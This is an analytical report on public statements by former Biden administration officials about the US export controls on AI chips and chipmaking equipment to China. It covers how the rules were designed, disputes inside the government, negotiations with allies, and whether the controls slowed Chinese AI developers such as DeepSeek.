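# What the officials behind the US chip export controls have said about them since late 2024

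## The controls, the officials and the public record

Export controls require a company to get a government licence, which the government often refuses, before it sends listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration used them to cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from the machines that make such chips. It tightened these controls in October 2023 and December 2024, and a week before leaving office it issued another rule on AI chip sales worldwide. Since late 2024 the officials responsible have said in exit interviews, speeches, podcasts and essays why they drew the limits where they did, whether the limits slowed China, and what China would have done without them.

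### Chips, machines and the companies that make them

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel, so they suit chips that perform many calculations at once.

A leading AI data centre might hold 100,000 chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The chips have to exchange data quickly with each other and with their own memory. If the memory is slow, a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars sits idle much of the time. People in the field call the computing power available to train and run models "compute".

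Very few companies make leading AI chips, the fast memory they use or the equipment needed to manufacture them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Nvidia accounted for about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China when the controls began, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory. The main makers of chipmaking equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

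Every advanced chip factory depends on American technology, which gives the US government its leverage. The government uses that leverage through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

### The rules up to January 2025

In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. According to a September 2025 reconstruction in The Wire China, an online magazine about China's economy, suppliers replied, in effect, that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 by invoking the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most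 advanced machines out of China.

Those measures aimed mostly at particular companies, but the October 2022 controls covered all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, required sellers to get a licence to sell China any chip above a set level of performance, and told them to expect a refusal. The same rules restricted machines for making advanced chips, the parts China would need to build such machines itself, and the work of Americans in advanced Chinese chip factories.

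In October 2023 BIS changed how it measured chip performance. The new measure covered the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia had adapted to stay under the first limit. BIS also extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

The rules of 2 December 2024 placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, and on more types of chipmaking machine. They also added 140 names to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment from almost anywhere, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had suitable controls of their own.

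The AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 set terms for selling AI chips around the world. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described it the next day in an exit interview, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025). He said a bank could buy a small number of chips for its own servers, up to about 1,700, without a licence. Large buyers could get many more, but some would have to meet security requirements for their data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the rule. Estevez disputes this in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), where he says the government only stopped enforcing the rule and that it is "still on the books".

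### Who held which post

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser for all four years of the Biden administration. He ran the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy across departments, and set up a technology directorate there. He described the administration's approach as "small yard, high fence", which meant strictly restricting a few technologies with military uses and leaving other trade open.

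Most of the officials who planned the controls in detail had argued for such controls before joining the government. Jason Matheny had led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan had co-written reports there urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all four were working on the National Security Council or in the White House science office. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra became a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

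Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, which recommended export controls on China in 2021. He spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department, though under Biden he was deputy senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He returned to the State Department for the first months of the second Trump administration.

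Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a growing part in the negotiations with the Dutch and the Japanese. Estevez ran BIS under her from April 2022, after 36 years at the Defense Department. Thea Kendler was the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, and Matt Borman was the senior career official on the same work. Commerce and the White House sometimes disagreed, notably about how powerful a chip Nvidia could keep selling to China after 2023.

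### The accounts

These are the main public accounts since late 2024, in order of date.

- October 2024. Sullivan speaks at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, while still in office.
- December 2024. Raimondo appears at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 7 December. Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, interview her for The Wall Street Journal, which prints the piece on 23 December.
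- January 2025. Estevez gives his exit interview at CSIS on the 14th. On his penultimate day in office he talks to a newspaper for the Financial Times' *'We've impeded China': departing official defends US export controls*. Lapowsky (2025), in *The New Cold Warrior*, profiles Sullivan for WIRED.
- 7 September 2025. The Wire China publishes its reconstruction, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials of the Biden and both Trump administrations.
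- Late 2025. Jordan Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, asks Sullivan about industrial policy and the risk of Chinese retaliation.
- Early 2026. Sullivan answers questions about the controls in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*.
- 23 March 2026. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, report for the Carnegie Endowment on interviews with 33 former Biden officials.
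- May/June 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, defends the controls in Foreign Affairs as part of a wider technology strategy.
- 21 June 2026. Estevez's interview with The Wire China appears.

Most of this public record comes from Sullivan and Estevez. Much of The Wire China's reporting on the inner workings of the policy comes from sources who stayed anonymous, some to discuss internal deliberations and others for fear of reprisals from the current administration.

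### What officials can testify to

Officials are good witnesses to what happened in front of them. Estevez told CSIS about Sunday-afternoon phone calls in which he, Raimondo and Sullivan went over the details of a single technical limit. He remembered wondering whether Sullivan, as national security adviser, ought to be doing something else. Few published documents would show that Sullivan worked at that level of detail. Officials' accounts are also often the best evidence outsiders have of what the participants wanted and where they disagreed.

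The officials were not all involved at the same stages. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, and Estevez started that April. He can speak from experience about how BIS finished the first rule and revised it over the next two years, but Sullivan and Chhabra are better placed to explain why the administration decided to act.

Writing a rule doesn't give an official special insight into its effects. Outsiders can estimate how many usable chips Chinese factories produce, or test how good Chinese models are, and a former official's opinion on either adds little unless it comes with figures. These officials are also judging their own work. At the exit interview, the host, Gregory Allen of CSIS, listed several signs that the controls had succeeded, called them a strong endorsement, and then asked Estevez whether he agreed and how he would score his own work.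 Estevez agreed, but said he was always hesitant to claim that things were going well. It is hard to learn much from his answer to such a leading question. Chivvis and Hsia had the same difficulty in their 33 interviews. They warn of the "self-descriptions, and perhaps self-aggrandizements" of the people they spoke to, and say they checked these against reporting from the time as far as they could.

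Some of the evidence is secret. When Allen raised the criticism that the controls were pushing China to make its own chips and machines instead of importing them, Estevez cited "a lot of readings in other rooms", evidently intelligence reports. These may well support him, but readers have only his word for what they contain and cannot tell how confident the analysts were. By June 2026 he no longer had all the information available to him at BIS, he told The Wire China, so his more recent judgements about Chinese progress lack that basis.

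Their current employers also matter. Chhabra leads national security policy at Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain if they run short of compute. Covington, a law firm with corporate clients, publicises Estevez's comments on its website, including his argument, in a January 2026 notice, that selling advanced chips to China would narrow the American lead. Those clients could want looser or tighter rules, so it is not obvious how the connection would influence him. Sullivan teaches at Harvard, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* identifies McGuire as a senior fellow there. Neither institution sells chips, but both men's reputations are tied to a policy that the Trump administration has since partly relaxed.

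The officials may still be right, but this suggests giving more weight to their awkward admissions than to their praise for the controls. Estevez conceded that BIS set its first chip limit in the wrong place. Raimondo's remark that holding China back was a "fool's errand" looks like another such admission, though her colleagues have since offered a milder reading of it.

### Estevez in October 2022

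Hindsight is a separate problem, and one way to detect it is to compare later accounts with what the same person said at the time. *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) is the transcript of a talk and question session at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, on 27 October 2022, twenty days after the first rules came out. Estevez was defending a new policy in front of the national press, so his remarks then are no more neutral than his later ones. But ChatGPT was still a month from release, so he could not shape his account to fit what followed.

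He said then that the controls were "purely about national security" and denied that they were meant to destroy China's economy. Asked about their effect on that economy, he listed uses for the best chips: sensors, radar, missile seekers, precision-guided weapons, autonomous vehicles, and AI, which he said China was already using to suppress its own population. In January 2025, he told CSIS that the semiconductor controls had "all been about" impeding China's ability to build large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that could threaten the United States and its allies.

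The later account has some basis. The 2022 rules singled out chips for AI and supercomputers, and CSIS explained that month that the limits targeted the kind of chips that data centres link together to train large models. But Estevez never mentioned language models in 2022, and AI was one item in a list made up largely of weapons technology. By 2026 he had moved back towards his original account, comparing access to the best chips with having better radar than the enemy. All three accounts include the military aim. He seems to have added the emphasis on language models once they were widely discussed.

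His account of how he weighed business interests also changed. In 2022 he told CNAS that BIS did "not balance trade with national security" and that he did not consult his counterpart on trade before acting. In January 2025 he described walking a tightrope, because a rule that hurt an American company badly enough could damage innovation and so become a security risk. In 2026 he said his team had always used a checklist that included "impact on industry". These statements are consistent if the health of the chip industry counts as part of national security, but his 2022 remarks gave no hint that he considered the impact on industry.

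Other things he said have held up. He was confident of reaching a deal with allies soon, and by the end of January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow the American lead. He warned against discounting Chinese ingenuity in the push for self-reliance, noted how much China was already spending on it, and said BIS had blocked parts for chipmaking machines partly to slow that effort. His view of Chinese capability has changed little since.

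When the moderator asked why the administration had acted in October, before the Dutch and Japanese were on board, Estevez replied that "the timing just worked out, frankly", though he added that going first showed allies the United States had something at stake. Former officials gave The Wire China a fuller explanation three years later. They said they had wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, its most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after Nancy Pelosi's visit, had made the step seem more urgent. Estevez had good reason not to say this while talks were still going on in The Hague and Tokyo.

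## What the officials recall about the design

### Why they acted

The officials who designed the October 2022 controls give different reasons for them. Estevez gives the most traditional one. He told The Wire China that as a Pentagon official he often testified about the need for "technological overmatch", meaning that American forces should never have to enter a fair fight. He expected AI to take over much of military logistics, command and autonomous weaponry, so he wanted the United States to stay ahead in it, an argument that holds even if AI improves slowly.

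Sullivan relied more on a prediction about how important AI would become. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT came out, he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to leading in it. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that while in office he took seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a few years but never thought it certain.

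The prediction came from the scaling laws, a pattern in which AI models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. A 2020 paper by researchers who later founded Anthropic measured the pattern. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls that when he joined the White House in 2021, he believed the pattern would continue but couldn't prove it. McGuire told CFR that some colleagues were completely sure it would, while he thought it was a strong possibility. They all thought the controls would be worth imposing whether or not it did.

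WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, published in August 2025, draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Some said they explicitly had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system better than humans at all intellectual work. Some feared that a powerful system could help build even better ones, so that a country with a small lead would soon have an enormous one. Others worried about automated hacking, propaganda or new biological weapons. A few had concerns that weren't directly about AI, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that the Chinese military then used to develop hypersonic missiles.

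Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" to make sense, and that the administration justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Chhabra is more candid about that justification in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, from September 2025. He says language models were a big focus in 2022, but people found it easier to understand that the chips could help design weapons. He adds that the chips could do this, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. If he is right, the weapons argument could not have justified the policy by itself.

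Chhabra now works for Anthropic, so he has some reason to stress language models. But Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, so the interest in compute wasn't hindsight. Estevez's later emphasis on language models is also more credible because the White House staff who brought him the plan were already thinking about them. It is harder to tell how many of those staff had AGI in mind at the time, because the officials who told WIRED about this were speaking three years later, when far more people took the idea seriously.

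### From dependence to denial

The original proposal, in an April 2020 paper that Khan co-wrote, was milder. It called for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". China could still buy the chips, and the United States and its allies would keep the power to cut off the supply later. One former official told WIRED that work on the equipment controls began during the transition before Biden took office.

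By 2021 some of the new officials thought this wasn't enough. Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's best chips could assemble as much compute as they could afford, and if the scaling laws held, compute was the main thing they needed. So the officials decided to deny China the chips as well as the machines. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Chivvis and Hsia date the decision to the summer of 2021, when the National Security Council's technology directorate set out its approach in an internal strategy paper and a committee of cabinet-level officials approved it.

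The officials also dropped the older "n minus 2" rule of thumb, which meant keeping China about two generations behind the best technology. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that this idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival. In September 2022, Sullivan announced that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

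Chivvis and Hsia give a technical reason for the change. A developer who can't get the newest chips can link together more of the older ones. This uses more electricity and costs more, but most officials assumed China would find a way to manage. So even if China's chips were two generations behind, its AI might be hardly behind at all.

This reasoning has no obvious limit, since it also applies to chips that are three generations old. Sullivan told Schneider about a breakfast with someone he respected in the technology field, who wanted a "big yard" covering even ordinary older chips. Sullivan instead wanted a threshold that separated national security from general commerce. He thought a narrower policy would last longer, though he admitted there was "no algorithm for this".

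### Commerce, the Treasury and the White House

Estevez told The Wire China that his team worked through a checklist before each major control. They asked what they were trying to achieve and whether the control would achieve it, "or are we kidding ourselves?" They also asked whether BIS could enforce it, what it would do to industry, whether they needed allies, and how the other side would likely retaliate.

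One item on that list is hard to reconcile with what Buchanan, one of the policy's main advocates, remembers. He told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls was that the US government couldn't enforce them, and that he never heard it at the time. He rejects the argument but agrees that BIS has far too little money. Perhaps BIS discussed enforcement and the White House didn't.

Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored rule. He told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but agreed on the direction. Chivvis and Hsia describe a deeper split, with the National Security Council and the Defense, State and Energy departments on one side and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury under Janet Yellen on the other. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China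 down and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, an argument the chip industry also made. Raimondo leaned toward Treasury's view, but Biden sided with the National Security Council.

Both accounts can be right. The first plan was ready by late 2021, months before Estevez took office. He argued mostly with the people who had to write the rule, and by then they were arguing over its scope. Chivvis and Hsia had sources in the Treasury, whose objections went further. They conclude that the dispute and lobbying by companies such as Nvidia delayed the controls and made the first version more cautious. Their study's acknowledgements thank Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire, so it isn't a fully independent check.

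### The H800

The most widely admitted mistake concerns a single technical limit. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations it could perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.

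Nvidia's A100 was just over the first threshold and exactly at the second. The newer H100 scored more than 15,000 for processing and had an interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing performance for AI work but cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Because the H800 was below the second threshold, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

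The interconnect test had some logic, since chips that train a model together need fast connections. But engineers can partly make up for slow connections by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be restricted. BIS also restricted chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they packed that performance into a small enough area, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

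Estevez told CSIS that "we realized we had the parameter wrong". He said that when he arrived, almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor. Commerce then hired people with that experience to run its new subsidies for American chip factories, and he talked to them, to AI companies and to chip designers. Sullivan told Schneider that the interconnect criterion "didn't make sense" and that "we were learning as we went". Buchanan says he would have used the 2023 measure from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner.

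The three men broadly agree, and the change in the rule supports their account. They treat the problem as a technical error, and it may have been one. But given what Chivvis and Hsia found about lobbying and disputes between departments, the weaker test could also have been partly a compromise, and none of the accounts settles the question.

The same question arises over the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits. McGuire told CFR that leaving it unrestricted was "an oversight", and several Biden officials told WIRED that they would have blocked it with more time. But Commerce and the White House had argued over how powerful a chip Nvidia could go on selling after 2023, so it is unlikely that everyone overlooked the H20.

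### Persuading allies or compelling them

McGuire calls chipmaking equipment the foundation of the policy, because a country with the right machines can eventually make its own chips. The United States could block advanced chips by itself, but not the equipment, because two of the five main suppliers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, are foreign. If only American companies stopped selling, they would lose sales and China would still get many of the machines it wanted.

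The administration chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments, though it could have invoked the foreign direct product rule to block sales of their companies' machines on the grounds that they contained American technology. Estevez told WIRED that the pitch was simply that AI was the future, "and they bought that". The three governments signed an agreement in January 2023 at Blair House, the president's guest house in Washington.

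Sullivan is now unsure about this choice. He told Schneider that negotiating "obviously meant China got access to more manufacturing equipment" than it would have if the United States had coerced its allies. He still believes coercion does lasting damage, because allies who feel bullied will gradually try to depend less on the United States, but he says he can't prove it. He regards the second Trump administration's rougher treatment of allies as an experiment that will show who was right. He remembers no serious fights inside the government over whether to coerce allies.

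Schneider told Sullivan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled three times, an eightfold increase, but told Buchanan only that they had doubled after the controls. He gave no amounts or dates for either claim. Neither guest disputed that exports had risen sharply. However, total exports include machines for ordinary chips, which the controls were never meant to stop, and machines that Chinese companies stockpiled because they expected tighter rules. Sullivan mentions the stockpiling and suggests that quicker deadlines could have reduced it without any coercion. The rise in exports supports his concession, but it doesn't show how much of that rise a tougher approach would have prevented.

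Buchanan describes a blanket ban on equipment under the foreign direct product rule as the more aggressive option and says he would have liked to do more, faster. Estevez defends negotiation. He told CSIS that it may be unwise to impose the rule on a country that hosts American forces and could be hit by missiles in a war, when the United States could reach an agreement with it. He also opposes the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the rule to chipmaking equipment, saying to The Wire China that a blanket rule would take away the government's ability to bargain.

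His own recollections, however, make it hard to separate persuasion from coercion. He told WIRED that American negotiators were "certainly threatening to use" the rule even when they didn't use it. He also told The Wire China that some governments were happier for Washington to impose the rule, because they could then blame the Americans for the lost sales. He didn't say which governments, but if they included the Dutch or the Japanese, coercion might have damaged goodwill less than Sullivan feared.

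Estevez and Chhabra also disagree about how good the resulting deal was. American companies may not service advanced machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese companies still may. Estevez thinks the agreements came close to treating everyone equally. He says they covered major repairs and that the Chinese can do routine maintenance themselves. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that restricting servicing and components should be the next step.

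### Retaliation and rare earths

Before the controls came out, Sullivan's team discussed how China might retaliate, including by restricting rare earths. China processes most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. Sullivan told The Wire China that "small yard, high fence" was partly a message to Beijing. By restricting only a few technologies, the administration was showing that it could go further but had chosen not to, so China should be careful about how hard it retaliated.

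China responded mildly at first, restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Sullivan calls this response "quite manageable" and contrasts it with 2025, when President Trump announced 145 percent tariffs, China restricted rare earths and Washington backed down.

The sequence of events fits Sullivan's theory, but it doesn't show why China held back. The message may not have been very clear. A former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration", and Sullivan had just called for the largest possible lead, which doesn't sound like restraint. Estevez says China learned to exploit chokepoints by watching the American controls, so it may have reacted mildly in 2022 partly because it didn't yet know how to do more.

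Estevez is firm that the chip controls did not cause the rare earth restrictions. He told The Wire China that the restrictions were a response to tariffs, and that if China had wanted to retaliate over chips, it would have done so when the chip rules came out. That is plausible for the first restrictions. But China expanded them in the autumn of 2025, right after the Trump administration announced an export control that would extend the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Estevez had considered a similar rule but decided against it because he thought BIS should investigate companies one by one. Some of these affiliates were harmless, he thought, and blocking sales to them would only cost American and allied companies money.

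Sullivan admits that his administration did too little about rare earths. It invested in American and allied producers, he told Schneider, but China responded by driving down prices or putting a processing plant out of business, and the US government was slow to adapt. If China had cut off supplies the day after the October 2022 controls, he says, he would have dropped everything for a crash programme like the one that produced the COVID vaccines. His team had identified the weakness before it imposed the controls, and the country was still exposed when the team left office, so the policy depended on China choosing not to use its strongest means of retaliation.

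### The AI diffusion rule

By January 2025 the officials were also worried about chips outside China. A former official described the aim to Chivvis and Hsia as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers", in which only American companies would run large clusters of advanced chips, and only in trusted countries. The AI diffusion rule was the broadest attempt to limit where such chips went.

Estevez makes the rule sound less restrictive. He told The Wire China that the main point was not to reduce the number of chips sold. Approved companies in countries that had agreements with the United States could buy more than they were likely to need for some time. They would have to secure their data centres and follow rules on remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad. He had told CSIS that the rule was also meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers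 that make up a trained AI model.

He "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in the rule, though he didn't say which, but he still considers the overall method good policy. In the Middle East, where companies were planning huge data centres, he worried more about Chinese companies using the chips remotely than about someone smuggling them to China.

McGuire told CFR that the Trump administration hasn't replaced the rule. He said the Biden administration had also put some restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American cloud services just before it left office, and the Trump administration removed them. As a result, he said, DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers.

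## Their verdicts on whether the controls slowed China

### Raimondo and Estevez in their last weeks

Raimondo gave the most quoted verdict when she told Ward and Fitch in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". She added that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme to support US chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls".

Raimondo sounds less dismissive in the rest of the article, which Nenni reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki as *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*. She called the controls "speed bumps" and said the way to win was to "run faster, out innovate them". The reporters paraphrased two of her most important claims, that the restrictions hadn't held back China's progress and that keeping sensitive technology from Beijing was still important, so it's hard to know how strongly she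 meant either. Of the smartphone that Huawei released during her 2023 visit to China, she said, "It's not a very good phone." Her point was that its chips were weaker than American ones, so she evidently thought China was still behind in chips.

A year earlier she had sounded much tougher. Martin (2023), in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, reported that she told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." She promised that if a company redesigned a chip to get just under the limit and it still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". She didn't keep that promise. Nvidia designed three more chips for China, and one of them, the H20, was still legal when she left office.

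She had a reason to promote a different programme each time. In 2023 she was asking Congress for more money for BIS, and in 2024 she was defending the CHIPS Act weeks before Donald Trump, who had called it "so bad", took office. After leaving office herself, she took a position in between. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, she says it would be foolish to let China have cutting-edge technology with military uses. But she also wants the world to run on "American AI rails", so she thinks controls should be "precision strikes" against only the most sophisticated chips and equipment.

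At CSIS, an online questioner asked Estevez whether Raimondo had called his strategy foolish. He replied that she was arguing for investment, "not that what we're doing in BIS is worthless". When The Wire China asked him about the remark in June 2026, he explained it differently, saying that he and Raimondo both believed there was a "time limit" on how well the controls would work. Raimondo had recruited him and was still his boss when he first answered, so he isn't a neutral interpreter of her remark.

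But Estevez's description of his own work was close to Raimondo's. He told CSIS he sometimes felt he was "running down an alley throwing garbage cans behind me", and he called the controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path". They disagreed mainly about priorities. Raimondo ranked the subsidies above the controls, while Estevez called the controls "absolutely necessary" but not sufficient. Both thought the controls could slow China but not stop it. Raimondo made the effect sound small, while Estevez told the Financial Times that the policy had been successful. Neither said how much time China had lost, so it isn't clear whether they disagreed about the size of the effect.

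### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Three days after The Wall Street Journal printed Raimondo's interview, DeepSeek released a model called V3. Its technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that had been legal until October 2023 because of the flaw in the first rule. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That figure covers only the final training run, so it is much less than DeepSeek spent on developing the model, which also included earlier research and experiments.

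Interviewing Estevez at CSIS on 14 January 2025, Allen said that V3 competed in some respects with the best open models, such as Meta's, and that DeepSeek had trained it on H800s. He added that DeepSeek's chief executive had recently named the export controls as the company's biggest challenge, ahead of money and staff. Estevez cited similar statements by Chinese AI companies to the Financial Times as evidence that the policy was working.

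This is decent evidence that the controls hurt, because an executive who is trying to raise money and hire engineers has little to gain from announcing that he can't get enough chips. But he might hope that complaining would encourage Washington to relax the rules or Beijing to help him. A company can also be short of chips and still produce excellent models. DeepSeek did so when it released R1 on 20 January, six days after the CSIS event and on the day Biden left office. It had made R1 by training V3 further to reason at length before answering.

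Two weeks later Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to replace Raimondo. "DeepSeek is an export control failure," they said in the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They thought R1 rivalled the leading American models. They blamed the H800 loophole, which they said lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers had kept open for over a year. They also blamed the smuggling of more powerful chips through countries such as Singapore.

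The senators still supported export controls, and thought DeepSeek probably couldn't have trained R1 as effectively if the government had imposed them promptly and enforced them properly. They asked Lutnick to strengthen the AI diffusion rule, restrict the H20, act against smuggling and close gaps in the equipment controls. Those gaps let several advanced factories belonging to SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, buy American machines even though SMIC itself was on the Entity List. The evidence for the loophole is strong, because DeepSeek itself reported using H800s. The senators were less sure that smuggling had helped DeepSeek, and wrote only that the company had "possibly" used H100s.

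Chhabra also saw DeepSeek as a reason to keep the controls. By the time he spoke to ChinaTalk in September 2025, he was working for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same argument. Chhabra said China had talented engineers and plenty of electricity and capital, and lacked only the hardware. If it had the chips as well, he said, "we'd be in a much tighter race today".

He may well be right, but his argument is hard to test as stated. If Chinese models were poor, he could say the controls were working, and when they are good, he can say they would have been better with more chips. The Trump administration's decision to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the Biden limits permitted, may provide a rough test. If Chinese developers catch up quickly once they have H200s, a lack of chips was probably holding them back, though it would be hard to separate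 the effect of the H200s from everything else that changed at the same time.

V3 and R1 are also weaker evidence about the controls than either side suggests. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which were slower than H100s mainly in their connections to other chips, so the controls had barely weakened the hardware it used. Chips stay useful for years, so the October 2023 rule could have a large effect only once Chinese companies needed more computing power than they had already bought. In January 2025 it was too early to say much about that effect.

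### What Chinese factories could produce

Most of the figures in Estevez's exit interview came from Allen. Allen said SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips. He said only about 20 percent of the chips worked as of November 2024, and SMIC couldn't expand because it lacked equipment under US export controls. He concluded that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips".

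Allen had heard the figures from someone who was talking to people in Huawei's supply chain. Estevez agreed with Allen's general conclusion but didn't confirm the figures.

He had just explained why a low success rate might not matter much. A Chinese factory without the best machines can still print fine circuits by using an older machine several times on the same layer. TSMC tried this in the 2010s, then waited for better machines before going further. The method is slow and spoils many chips, which would ruin an ordinary company, but a subsidised one can keep going and make "a lot of chips at low yields". The shortage of machines therefore matters more than the waste, because subsidies can't buy equipment that nobody is allowed to sell.

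Allen had also heard that TSMC, not SMIC, had made the great majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, despite the American ban on supplying Huawei. He took this as a sign that the equipment controls had held SMIC back. Matt Borman, the career official who worked on the rules under Estevez, made a similar argument at a CSIS discussion in 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he conceded that China had obtained some items despite the controls but took comfort that Chinese factories hadn't made them.

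That is a reasonable defence of the equipment controls. But if Allen's information was right, most of the supply of China's leading AI chip at the time had got past a different American control meant to stop TSMC from working for Huawei.

In June 2026 Estevez was still sure that China couldn't make comparable chips and was even further behind in equipment. He told The Wire China that Chinese companies had to link more chips of lower quality, with worse software, and use more money and electricity. Huawei had announced in April that DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to run on Ascend chips, which Estevez thought had more to do with inference than with training. The magazine noted reports that DeepSeek had trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips. If those reports are accurate, they support his view of Huawei's chips, but they also mean that DeepSeek was still getting the American chips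 it wanted.

### How to measure the gap

The Wire China's interviewer suggested to Estevez that by some measures Chinese AI companies were level with American ones, and that even if the gap had grown recently, they weren't years behind. He answered that his team had never expected "a huge gap" and had wanted to keep it as big as they could. By that standard, almost any American lead would count as success unless someone can show how large it would have been without the controls.

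Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, made a related complaint to Sullivan in the summer of 2025. In his view, defenders of the controls had first promised to deny China cutting-edge military uses of AI, and then to stop it building the most advanced models. Now, he said, they hoped only that the United States could run about ten times as many AI "workers" as China, an estimate he attributed to the researcher Lennart Heim. Sullivan replied that the aim had always been an advantage in national security, though language models had changed his view of which chips mattered for it. He said the controls gave the United States "a distinct advantage at the frontier", but wouldn't say whether the tenfold estimate was right.

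Labenz is right that the standard has changed, but the new one may be a better measure of the controls' effect. A company with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model, but it will then struggle to serve that model to hundreds of millions of people or to run thousands of copies on long tasks. Tests that compare one Chinese model with one American model don't measure this difficulty.

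McGuire gives the clearest reason to think a lack of compute holds China back. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, recorded in late 2025, he divides the ingredients of AI into hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications. He thinks China is roughly level with the United States or ahead in all but hardware, where it can't match American chips in quality or quantity. If so, a shortage of chips is the obvious explanation for any American lead. His ratings are rough judgements, though, and he admits that someone could find a technical shortcut that needs less compute.

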